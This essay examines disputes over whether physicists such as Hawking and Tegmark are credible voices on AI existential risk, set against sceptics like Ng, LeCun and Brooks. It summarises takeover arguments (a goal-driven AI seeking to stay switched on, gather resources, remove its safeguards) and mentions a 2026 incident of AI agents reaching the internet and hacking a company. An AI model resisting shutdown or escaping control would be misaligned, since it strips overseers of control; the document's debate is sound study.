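# Disputes over whether physicists are credible authorities on AI risk

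## The warnings, the objectors and the question between them

Since 2014, several well-known physicists, including Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. Prominent AI researchers answered that the people giving the warning did not build AI. The resulting dispute is about both what AI might do and whose views on that deserve a hearing.

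Most of today's leading AI systems come from machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a system trained on enough labelled pictures can learn to pick out the ones with cats in them. The large language models behind chatbots learn in broadly the same way from huge amounts of text. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, which nobody has built yet. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never fall.

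The usual argument that superintelligence poses such a risk appears in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, from December 2014, by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the problem. A system that makes and carries out plans will do better at almost any goal if it stays switched on and controls more resources. People find it very hard to write down everything they value, so the goal they give it will probably leave something out. A capable enough system could then destroy humanity without malice, as a side effect of pursuing that goal. Muehlhauser expected such machines later than most AI scientists did, but he wanted research to start early because he thought it would take decades.

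No step of that argument comes from physics. Physicists nonetheless did much to put the conclusion in front of a large public.

### The people

Hawking, who died in 2018, was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who worked on quantum gravity, and he was by far the most famous of them. His bluntest warning came in December 2014, when an interviewer asked him about the new software he used to speak, which included a word predictor that machine learning engineers had helped to build. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He expected such a system to redesign itself faster and faster while people, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind.

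Tegmark is a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He made his name in the field with precise measurements of the universe, and outside it with the idea that reality is fundamentally a mathematical structure. In 2014 he and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy and grant-making body whose open letters later attracted many more signatories to the warnings. In *Cosmic Quest*, a 2014 interview, Naff credited him with having "rallied" Hawking and others to speak. Anthony Aguirre, another FLI founder who now runs the institute, is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He also helped create the forecasting site Metaculus, according to his biography on Keep the Future Human.

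Frank Wilczek, also at MIT, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the strong nuclear force. Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, had worried publicly about human survival for longer than the others. He published *Our Final Century* in 2003 and later co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The best-known objectors were all insiders, people whose main work is building or researching AI systems. Andrew Ng taught machine learning at Stanford and co-founded both Google Brain, an early deep learning team, and the online-course company Coursera. Yann LeCun developed a type of neural network that became standard in image recognition, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He has since started his own company, AMI Labs, and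 has not softened his position. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* while the industry was arguing over a run of incidents with rogue AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab for a decade and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner (MIT CSAIL, *Former CSAIL director's fear*). He answered the warnings in November 2014 in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*.

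### The newspaper article of May 2014

The release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted a short article by Hawking, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, which the British newspaper *The Independent* published on 1 May 2014. The headline named only Hawking. Three of the four were physicists, but Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the leading university textbook on AI, so the objection about credentials does not apply to him.

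Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argued in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Further off, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic upheaval. Beyond that, they imagined machines that could outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons people could not understand. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

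They gave only brief grounds for so large a conclusion. They pointed to recent successes, such as self-driving cars and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to heavy investment in the field at the time. They stated that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. They took from the mathematician Irving Good the idea, published in 1965, that a machine smarter than people could repeatedly improve its own design. They also compared the situation to an alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, to which people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on.

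Only the statement about particles belongs to physics. Good's idea concerns software design, and Russell was the only one of the four with professional knowledge of that. The alien comparison is meant to rouse the reader, and it assumes that something powerful is coming, which is much of what the sceptics doubted. The article also doesn't explain why a machine nobody meant to be hostile would do harm, a step Muehlhauser spelled out seven months later. The four gave no probability and no date firmer than "the coming decades".

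They wrote that little serious research on the problem was going on outside four non-profit institutes, which they listed, and made the modest request that everyone ask what they could do to improve the odds. One of the four was FLI, which Tegmark had just co-founded. Another was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board, according to a notice the University of Cambridge (2014) published a few days later. The biographical notes under the article mentioned Wilczek's Nobel Prize and Russell's textbook but neither of these ties. The ties don't make the recommendation wrong, but a reader who took it on trust might have wanted to know about them.

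### What physicists said they had to offer

The argument that physicists repeat most often is a longer version of that one sentence about particles. A brain is matter and obeys the same laws as any other matter. Thinking is something this matter does, a way of taking in and transforming information. No known law of physics limits thinking to living cells or prevents anything from thinking better than a human brain. So a machine that outthinks people is possible, and building one is a matter of engineering. Tegmark gave more or less this account to Oertelt in *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish* (2017). Wilczek (2015), in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, reached the same conclusion from the biologist Francis Crick's hypothesis that mind emerges from matter. If Crick was right, Wilczek wrote, natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how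 they come to exist, though he admitted that the word "only" covered a lot.

Hawking's version is the most concise. In an October 2016 speech, printed in full in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said he saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve. He concluded that computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it.

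If brains and computers can achieve the same things, it follows that a computer can match a person, but not that it can surpass one. That requires the further premise that brains fall short of what matter can do, which other physicists supplied. Tegmark told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work*, that it would take a lot of hubris to think that people are the best possible arrangement of quarks for processing information. Rees (2015) gave a more concrete reason in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, perhaps to about the present human level, and that silicon does not face those limits.

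Brooks doubted the premise that brains and computation are the same thing, which he called an "intellectual shortcut". He wrote that the pioneers of computing had used the brain as a metaphor for their machines, and that later generations had reversed the metaphor and forgotten it was one. He would not believe in simulated people until he saw a simulated worm brain produce everything a worm does. Still, he said only that the premise might be false, and his weightier argument was about how long AI would take to develop. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone could land one on a branch as birds do, and that took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He thought that malevolent AI was probably centuries away and that, with spectacular luck, thirty years might bring AI with the "intentionality of a lizard".

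This has aged badly as a forecast. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated with one another, found a way onto the internet and hacked another company, which is well beyond the abilities of a lizard. But the logical point still holds. Knowing that physics permits a machine is not enough to work out when it will arrive or how hard it will be to control. Tegmark accepts the part about timing. He told 80,000 Hours that once one grants the possibility, the question is how long it will take. Rees thought in 2015 that people disagreed about little besides timing, since few of them doubted where AI was heading. The laws of physics are not much help in judging timing or control, and a cosmologist has no obvious advantage on either over anyone else who reads the literature.

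Physicists have given other reasons for speaking up. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, Wilczek granted that a theoretical physicist might seem an odd choice to talk about the future of mind. He argued that minds need hardware, and that AI had progressed because of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more components. This is a fair claim to relevance, although his forecast was not alarming. In the same talk, he expected machines to take decades, if not centuries, to overtake people.

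Cosmologists also have an unusual sense of how much future there is to lose. Tegmark told Naff that life may have billions or trillions of years ahead of it, and vastly more space than it now occupies, and that humanity is playing "Russian roulette" with its own civilisation. If he is right about the size of that future, a catastrophe would be a greater loss, but this doesn't affect how likely one is.

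Physicists also cite duty as a reason to speak out. Rees, in Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, said that scientists have a responsibility to get the best scientific ideas into politics. Aguirre explained in Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* that he wrote his 2025 essay because he felt he should, as a scientist, tell "the unvarnished truth". The memory of the atomic bomb underlies this sense of duty, and Tegmark has invoked it directly. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton calculated the odds that the explosion would set off a runaway reaction and destroy the world. Tegmark urged AI companies to do the equivalent, and said that his own calculation had given a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, as The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported. The comparison is a good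 argument for making companies show their calculations, but it is weaker support for the 90% figure, because Compton could draw on measured nuclear reactions and nobody has a theory of AI control anywhere near as well tested.

The physicists also issued different warnings, so anyone who asks whether "the physicists" are right has to say which claim they mean. Hawking said in 2016 that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity and that nobody yet knew which. Wilczek was most alarmed by military AI, because machines built to be alert to threats might become paranoid. Aguirre, writing in 2025, wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

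### Whether it is true, and whom to believe

In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), Rees recalls meeting an Indian tycoon at Davos who heard he was Astronomer Royal and asked whether he did the Queen's horoscopes. Rees replied, straight-faced, that if she wanted one, he was the person she would ask. The tycoon then seemed eager for predictions, so Rees predicted fluctuating markets and trouble in the Middle East. The man listened closely until Rees confessed that he was an astronomer, not an astrologer, and then lost all interest. Rees says he was right to, because scientists are "rotten forecasters".

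The two predictions were as safe after the confession as before it, but the tycoon's reason for listening had changed. He had been deferring, which means believing something because a trusted person says it, without judging the argument oneself. Deferring isn't foolish in itself, since everybody defers to doctors and to the engineers who certify bridges. But he was mistaken about the kind of expert he had in front of him.

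The dispute over physicists and AI confuses the same two questions: whether the warning is true, and whether a listener who cannot judge it should defer to the person giving it. The credential objection, which says a warning deserves little weight because the speaker does not work in AI, applies only to the second question. If Hawking knew nothing about machine learning, the listener would have one less reason to believe him but no new reason to think him wrong, and physics would still permit clever machines. Likewise, a Nobel Prize adds nothing to the argument about particles, which anyone can follow and check.

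It is still reasonable to ask what a cosmologist knows about AI risk. Most people cannot assess how hard it would be to control a system that does not exist yet, so for them the speaker's record is evidence, and sometimes the only evidence they have. But the speaker's expertise does not settle how hard control would be. Brooks takes up both questions in his essay. He opens with a complaint about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", then argues at length about what machine learning can and cannot do, and that argument would be just as strong without the complaint.

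Deferring to AI scientists can also be a mistake. Muehlhauser pointed out that they are experts at building practical systems, which is a different skill from long-range forecasting. Deciding not to defer to Hawking on when superintelligence will arrive is therefore not in itself a reason to defer to LeCun.

Tegmark tried to avoid the problem when Oertelt asked him about LeCun, who expected human-level AI to take a long time. Tegmark said that LeCun might very well be right but might also be wrong, and that if there was a significant chance that the biggest event in history was coming soon, it was better to prepare too early than too late. A listener can weigh that argument without trusting either man. But it still needs a basis for the "significant chance", and the person Tegmark named as expecting human-level AI sooner than LeCun was the chief executive of Google DeepMind, an insider.

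## The objection that the people warning had never built AI

Within a few months of Brooks's complaint about people who were "in tech but not AI", magazines and blogs were using it as a standard reply to the warnings. They seldom aimed it specifically at physicists. They usually named Hawking alongside Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and objected that none of the three had built AI.

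### Ng and the overpopulation of Mars

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The interviewer presented him as a man who builds AI for a living and contrasted him with Musk and Hawking, "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ng himself was milder. Speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", he called the software his field was writing amazing and valuable, and said he saw no path for it to "turn evil".

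Ng said that computers were becoming more intelligent, which helped with search engines and speech recognition, but that most of the people he talked to didn't think the field was heading towards sentience or consciousness. When the interviewer asked whether forty more years of faster chips might produce sentient AI, Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He gave the example of programs that translated between English and Chinese. They had read nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently from machines. The interviewer remarked that this did not answer the question.

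Ng accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He said he didn't work on preventing that for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Crowding and pollution there may one day kill many colonists, and not caring may sound heartless, but he argued that nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He worried more about jobs, because he expected smart machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

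Ng claimed that dangerous AI is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet, not that it is impossible. The translation example is some evidence for the first claim. For the second, he said only that he himself did not know how to work on something so far away. Muehlhauser also expected a long wait but drew the opposite conclusion, because he thought the safety research would take decades too. The Mars comparison is also comforting because colonists could watch their planet fill up over generations, whereas the people worried about AI feared a problem that might leave very little time to react.

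Ng repeated the comparison in 2016 in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, and added a more technical reason. He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) still came from supervised learning, which needs examples already labelled with the right answer, and that the supply of these is limited. He hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, but wrote that "none of us can predict when there will be one". He also thought that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the risk, though, so long as he didn't have to join one.

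The remark about breakthroughs weakens his case more than he seems to have noticed. If human-level AI needs new ideas, and nobody in the field can predict when those will come, then "hundreds of years" is a guess, despite his position as chief scientist of Baidu.

### LeCun, Bengio and Brooks

LeCun's objections began as technical ones. In February, Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, asked him about the singularity, a predicted moment when machines improve so fast that humans lose control of progress. LeCun said that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence, but that AI researchers had always underestimated the difficulty. He compared research to driving in thick fog. After each new technique, researchers think they are on an open highway, but they are really in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He also thought that progress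 might follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens out. He said that futurists ignored whatever would slow progress and had an incentive to make bold predictions.

By 2015 LeCun was also asking what the people making such predictions had contributed. Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* reprinted some of the exchanges. LeCun said that, as far as he could tell, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who popularised the singularity, had contributed nothing to the science of AI. Kurzweil had "certainly" never written papers that taught the world how to make progress in it. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, so LeCun wasn't applying this test only to pessimists. He also complained that AI had been through several "winters", periods when interest and money dried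 up, because people had promised things they couldn't deliver.

LeCun applied the test to the pessimists too. When some people asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards, he replied, "Most of these people are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists", which doesn't answer their question. Ramez Naam quoted the reply in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015).

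In *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the magazine *Popular Science* said that "genuine A.I. researchers", who struggle to make systems work at all, were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them. It asked why "random, unsupported comments" from Gates or anybody else should persuade anyone otherwise. *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the magazine's March issue, added that even intellects like Musk and Hawking did not necessarily have a solid understanding of AI research.

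The March article also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and a pioneer of deep learning. He said that people in his field worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening", which might confuse the public and drive away investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might "take people like us as targets". These are good reasons to speak carefully in public, but they would apply equally if the warnings were true. They also show that researchers had something to lose if the public became frightened.

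Bengio gave his technical reasons in January 2016, when Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked him whether AI might start improving itself and slip out of control. He said that people did not build AI that way, and that a learning system improved slowly, over millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. "Really, our machines are dumb", he said. He still answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether it was important to think about the consequences, but he worried more about job losses and misuse by armies and advertisers than about a takeover. In an online discussion of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, a doctoral student in his laboratory said that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all already shifted on the issue. Bengio later changed sides altogether, and Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* contrasted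 his view with LeCun's.

Brooks aimed the objection most directly at physicists. In a lecture at Oxford in November 2018, Brooks (2018) listed people who feared that AI would kill everyone, including Hawking, Rees, whom he called "a dear friend", and an MIT professor. He said that the professor might be expected to know about AI, but was a professor of physics and had never given a talk on AI or computer science at MIT. Brooks did not name the professor then, but the description fits Tegmark, whom he later mentioned as a cosmologist.

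He then wondered aloud whether he was just "a grumpy old guy", and to be fair to the other side he set out what a machine would have to master on the way to superintelligence. This part of the lecture is much better than the jokes. Four pieces of tape on a stop sign had made one vision system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour limit. A person would never make that mistake, because they would see that the sign was red. The pixels of a red object in a photograph often aren't red, but the brain corrects for the lighting, which the network had never learned to do. The robot gripper that Brooks's company was selling in 2018 worked the same way as one at Stanford in 1978. Programs also struggled with sentences like "Sam pulled up a chair to the piano, but it was broken", where a reader has to picture the scene to know what "it" is. Language models have since learned to handle such sentences, but in 2018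 this was a fair list of unsolved problems.

Brooks also gave a reason why outsiders in particular would go wrong, which the others mostly left out. When a person does something well, onlookers can usually judge what else that person can do. They judge computers the same way, but there the method fails. A chess grandmaster can usually coach a beginner, he told WBUR (2016), but a chess program that could beat any grandmaster could only label moves as best or not best. The following year he published an essay on the errors behind what he called "hysteria" about AI. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quoted his conclusion that mistaken predictions lead people to fear things that won't happen, including an AI that might try to destroy humanity because its values differ from ours.

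In the same month as the Oxford lecture, Ford (2018) raised the objection in the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 people, most of them AI researchers and entrepreneurs. He wrote that a number of very prominent public figures had weighed in on AI, "none of whom are actual AI experts", and mentioned Musk, Henry Kissinger and the late Stephen Hawking. He conceded that "no one really knows" the answers to the big questions about AI's future, but still thought the experts' opinions deserved significant weight because they knew more than virtually anyone else about the current technology and what was coming next.

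Ford's position is reasonable, but his own book shows how little it settles. He asked his interviewees for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Only two answered on the record, Kurzweil with 2029 and Brooks with 2200. A reader who gives both opinions significant weight is left with a range of 171 years. LeCun, a third interviewee, had already said that Kurzweil had contributed nothing to the science.

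Most of the harshest versions of the objection came from people who did not build AI either. Ford describes himself as an author and futurist. The phrase "genuine A.I. researchers" and the contrast between Ng and people unfamiliar with the technology both came from a magazine writer. Naam had managed AI researchers but said he was not one. He asked what "actual AI researchers" thought, then added his own argument that companies have little reason to build sentient machines, since nobody wants a car that might refuse to drive. The argument is decent, but a reader who relied only on AI researchers, as his question suggested, would have had to disregard it.

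### The argument in steps

None of these people set the objection out formally. Put together from what they said, it runs like this:

1. Hawking, Rees, Tegmark and the others giving the warning do not build AI or do research on it.
2. People who do not do that work cannot judge where it is leading.
3. The people who do that work see no realistic path from current methods to a machine that could threaten humanity.
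4. Therefore the public should give the warning little weight.

The first two premises are about the speaker and bear only on whether to defer to Hawking and the others. The third reports what insiders think about AI. Once the insiders add their reasons, such as that translation programs need too much text, it becomes a technical argument that a listener can examine without considering who has built AI systems.

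Ng and Bengio described the systems of 2015 and 2016 accurately enough. Their conclusion also required showing that no better method would arrive soon, and neither Ng nor LeCun claimed to know that. LeCun told Ford that machines first had to learn how the world works by observation, for instance from videos. He said a breakthrough might come in two years and need ten more to become practical, or it might take ten or twenty years, and he had no idea which. Human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away. In his fog comparison, a driver who can't see the brick wall also can't see how far the open road runs, even if he knows the engine well.

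Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, gave an example from physics. Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, confidently stated that nobody would ever feasibly extract its energy. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilárd thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell chose this single case because the expert was wrong, so it cannot show how often experts are wrong. But it shows that experts can honestly report, with good knowledge of their field, that they see no path to a breakthrough, and that their report can be out of date within a day.

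The technical part also has to address the warning people actually gave. The argument Muehlhauser set out in 2014 requires only a capable machine with a goal that people have specified badly, not sentience or free will. Ng, however, talked about sentience and software turning evil. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the passage Marginal Revolution quoted that people were confusing intelligence with free will, and that a smart computer would not create its own goals.

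Ford put that version to LeCun. LeCun first said it was unrealistic that people clever enough to build such a machine would tell it to make as many paper clips as possible, which is the stock example. His more substantial answer was that nobody would have to write down all of a machine's values in advance, because people could train it to behave well, much as they bring up children. He added that worrying about control was like worrying about brakes and seat belts before anyone had invented the engine, which is much harder to invent. A critic could reply that early cars with bad brakes killed people a few at a time, and engineers could learn from the crashes, whereas the warning was about a mistake that would leave nobody to learn from it. Still, experience of training machines is relevant to whether training can reliably give them good values, and LeCun had far more of that experience than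 Hawking did.

The claim that the speaker had never built AI was true of Hawking and Rees but false of Russell, Hawking's co-author in *The Independent*. Musk was a harder case, since he had helped to found OpenAI and ran a carmaker developing self-driving software. When he called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in July 2017, some people argued that he must have seen the most advanced systems. David Ha, a researcher at Google, replied that he had access to them too and was "not impressed at all", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported that Brooks, speaking at MIT, suggested regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas instead. Ha was setting his own impression of the technology against Musk's, and neither reply was really about credentials.

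The objection also needs a reason to think that someone must have built AI to judge where it will lead. Brooks came closest to giving one with his point about chess programs. If outsiders regularly see one impressive performance and imagine a general ability, their alarm after each new demonstration is weak evidence. But this applies only to people who became worried because of a demonstration. It does not weaken an argument like Muehlhauser's, which starts from what a very capable machine would do and does not depend on whether today's machines are capable.

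Anyone who uses the standard should apply it to themselves. LeCun did so when Ford asked him about unemployment. He said he was not an economist, passed on what economists had told him, and declined to give his own opinion on a universal basic income. He was less careful a few minutes later, when he dismissed the idea that robots would want to take over the world by saying that the desire for power goes with testosterone, not intelligence. That may be right, but it is a claim about biology and psychology, and he cited no biologist or psychologist.

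### Scott Alexander's counter-list

In May 2015 Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post on Slate Star Codex, attacked the premise that insiders were unworried. Alexander wrote that when he first took an interest in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Gates, Musk and "MIT cosmologists" said they were concerned, people objected instead that no real experts were. He cited Naam's post, the interview with Ng and the *Popular Science* article on Gates as examples of the later objection.

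He answered with his own list, which he said would include only the most prestigious researchers, meaning full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists at large companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have made several strong statements in support of "some kind of view" about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both.

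Alexander listed ten living researchers, starting with Russell. Shane Legg had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Richard Sutton had co-written the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Jürgen Schmidhuber was a leading builder of neural networks, David McAllester's work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, and Murray Shanahan was a roboticist at Imperial College London. The others were Marcus Hutter, Steve Omohundro, Hans Moravec and Andrew Davison. Alexander also included two dead pioneers, Irving Good and Alan Turing. Turing had written that at some stage people should expect machines "to take control".

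The people on the list held different views, because someone could qualify by expecting superintelligence soon without fearing it. McAllester spoke of an "incredibly dangerous scenario" and Sutton said that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries, but Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. Davison expected enormous change within twenty or thirty years, but said little about whether it would be good or bad, except that he was not among the great optimists. So fewer than ten of the distinguished insiders on the list were giving anything like Hawking's warning. Alexander also thanked people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and FLI for their help with the post. Readers should know that both organisations wanted the public to take the risk seriously, although this doesn't make the quotations any less real.

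Alexander accused the journalists of "cherry-picked" quotation, saying they relied on the same few sceptics, above all Ng and LeCun, and never mentioned that other researchers disagreed. The accusation is fair to Naam, who quoted four sceptical researchers and no one on the other side. It is less fair to the interviewer in Splinter, who noted that some practitioners were more worried and described how Demis Hassabis had made Google set up an AI ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind. The Popular Science writer said he had picked his researchers for their experience, not for opinions they had already published. If so, he didn't cherry-pick, but a handful of interviews still can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

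Alexander worried that his list would suggest a war between two camps, when he thought they mostly agreed. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and had no obvious path to it, and that demands to ban AI research were idiotic. He accepted both points and wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Some of them expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in a 2014 survey did. He thought the two sides still disagreed about when to start preparing. His best evidence of common ground came from LeCun himself, who had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines".

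For LeCun and Bengio in 2015 and 2016, this is about right. It fits Ng less well, since he thought the effort premature and called the danger a phantom. Alexander also acknowledged a serious disagreement over whether AI could go very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. If it could, people need to do the safety work beforehand. If it can't, they can deal with problems as they appear. LeCun told Ford that he "absolutely" did not believe in such a jump. The agreement about bans didn't last. By 2025, Aguirre was asking governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

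The counter-list refutes the sweeping version of the credential objection's premise 3, that real AI researchers aren't worried, because Russell alone is a counterexample. But it can't show how common his view was. Ten names from a field of thousands are compatible with almost any division of opinion, and only a survey can settle that. Surveys were disputed too, including between Etzioni and Russell in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

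Alexander does not challenge premise 2 in his list, and in practice he accepts it. He included only people with strong credentials in AI, which is the standard the sceptics wanted and if anything a stricter one. Arguing on an opponent's terms is not dishonest. If only builders can judge, and eminent builders disagree, then their authority can't be used to dismiss the warning. If other people can judge too, the objection fails without any list. Neither result does much to establish Hawking's credibility. Someone who ignored him because he had never built AI can now listen to Russell and still ignore Hawking.

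A commenter called Harald K raised a different difficulty. He wrote that many astrophysicists believe in microbial life on Mars, probably because people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. For the same reason, he was not surprised that some AI researchers believed in superintelligence. Alexander replied that he could accept people distrusting AI researchers as biased, but not if they also distrusted everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another commenter, Steve Johnson, answered that both groups could easily be untrustworthy, for different reasons.

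Johnson is right that some questions may have no trustworthy expert. But his point also counts against the sceptical insiders, since a researcher who worries about losing investors has a motive to play down the danger. If he is right that there is nobody to trust, the credential objection loses its force along with the warnings, because it too depends on the public taking somebody's word.

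## How scientific fame carried the warnings

In January 2015 FLI published its first open letter on AI, and reporters covered it by quoting Hawking and Musk. That same week, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained about headlines that relied on "the same non-AI researchers". Its writer acknowledged that remarks from such brilliant people had "the ring of truth", even though AI was neither man's specialty. Galanos made a similar complaint in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), an academic study of the "prestigious commentators" who called AI an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos wrote that their expertise in other fields was undeniable, but that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable".

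Both writers were describing borrowed authority, in which an audience trusts someone's claim in one field because that person earned trust in another. Unlike the credential objection, which concerns what Hawking knew about AI, this charge concerns why people believed him, and it could be correct even if everything he said about AI was true.

### From Reddit to the news

Hawking sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists Musk, Rees and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as other members. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) also names the actor Morgan Freeman, in a somewhat amused tone.

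Hawking's answers to Reddit users' questions about AI came out in October 2015, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted them on FLI's website in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Tegmark introduced Hawking as "our Scientific Advisory Board member" and wrote that the answers were all over that day's world news, naming MSNBC, the Huffington Post, *The Independent* and *Time*.

The first question came from someone who taught AI and machine learning. This teacher told students that the real danger was complicated code doing something unexpected, and that the media had overblown the rest. Students who had seen the reports about Hawking and Musk challenged this in class. In a clear case of borrowed authority, they set a physicist's reported opinion against that of someone who taught the subject.

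Hawking agreed with the teacher that the media often misrepresented what people said, and wrote that the real risk with AI was competence, not malice. His example was someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may flood an anthill without hating ants. When a recent AI graduate asked whether he was talking about current systems, he said he was not. He wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, so readers should not trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would arrive in their lifetimes. Two others asked why a machine that had never evolved would have a drive to survive or compete. He answered with the argument Muehlhauser had used, that survival and resources help with almost any goal, and credited it to Steve Omohundro.

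Omohundro is an AI researcher and was one of the ten on Scott Alexander's list. So an insider's argument reached the public because a physicist repeated it, and the advocacy group Hawking advised then publicised both his answers and the coverage. Hawking behaved well, telling readers where the argument came from and warning them against confident forecasters. But a headline has room for one name, and editors were always going to choose Hawking's over Omohundro's. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the British press, found that *The Independent* was still attributing the sentence about competence to Hawking years later.

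The connection with FLI also matters because the famous people who warned about AI may not have reached their views independently. Scientific American's 2015 column *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* treated the number of famous worriers as evidence. It was one thing for an easily spooked public to mistrust AI, the columnist wrote, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" The next paragraph explained that all three were responding to an initiative by Tegmark. If that is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion alone, a point the columnist did not make. The explanation is probably too simple, though, since Hawking's most famous sentence on the subject answered a BBC interviewer's question about his speech software.

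### The letter that AI researchers signed

The open letter of January 2015 should have been harder to present as a physicist's warning, because AI researchers were prominent among its signatories. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published on 11 January by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed. It named Russell first, followed by the president of the main association of AI researchers and a research director at Microsoft, and listed Hawking and Musk near the end, among the centre's own advisers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the letter the same day under the headline *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. On the list of prominent signatories now attached to FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th, though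 some of the people above them may have signed after the first reports.

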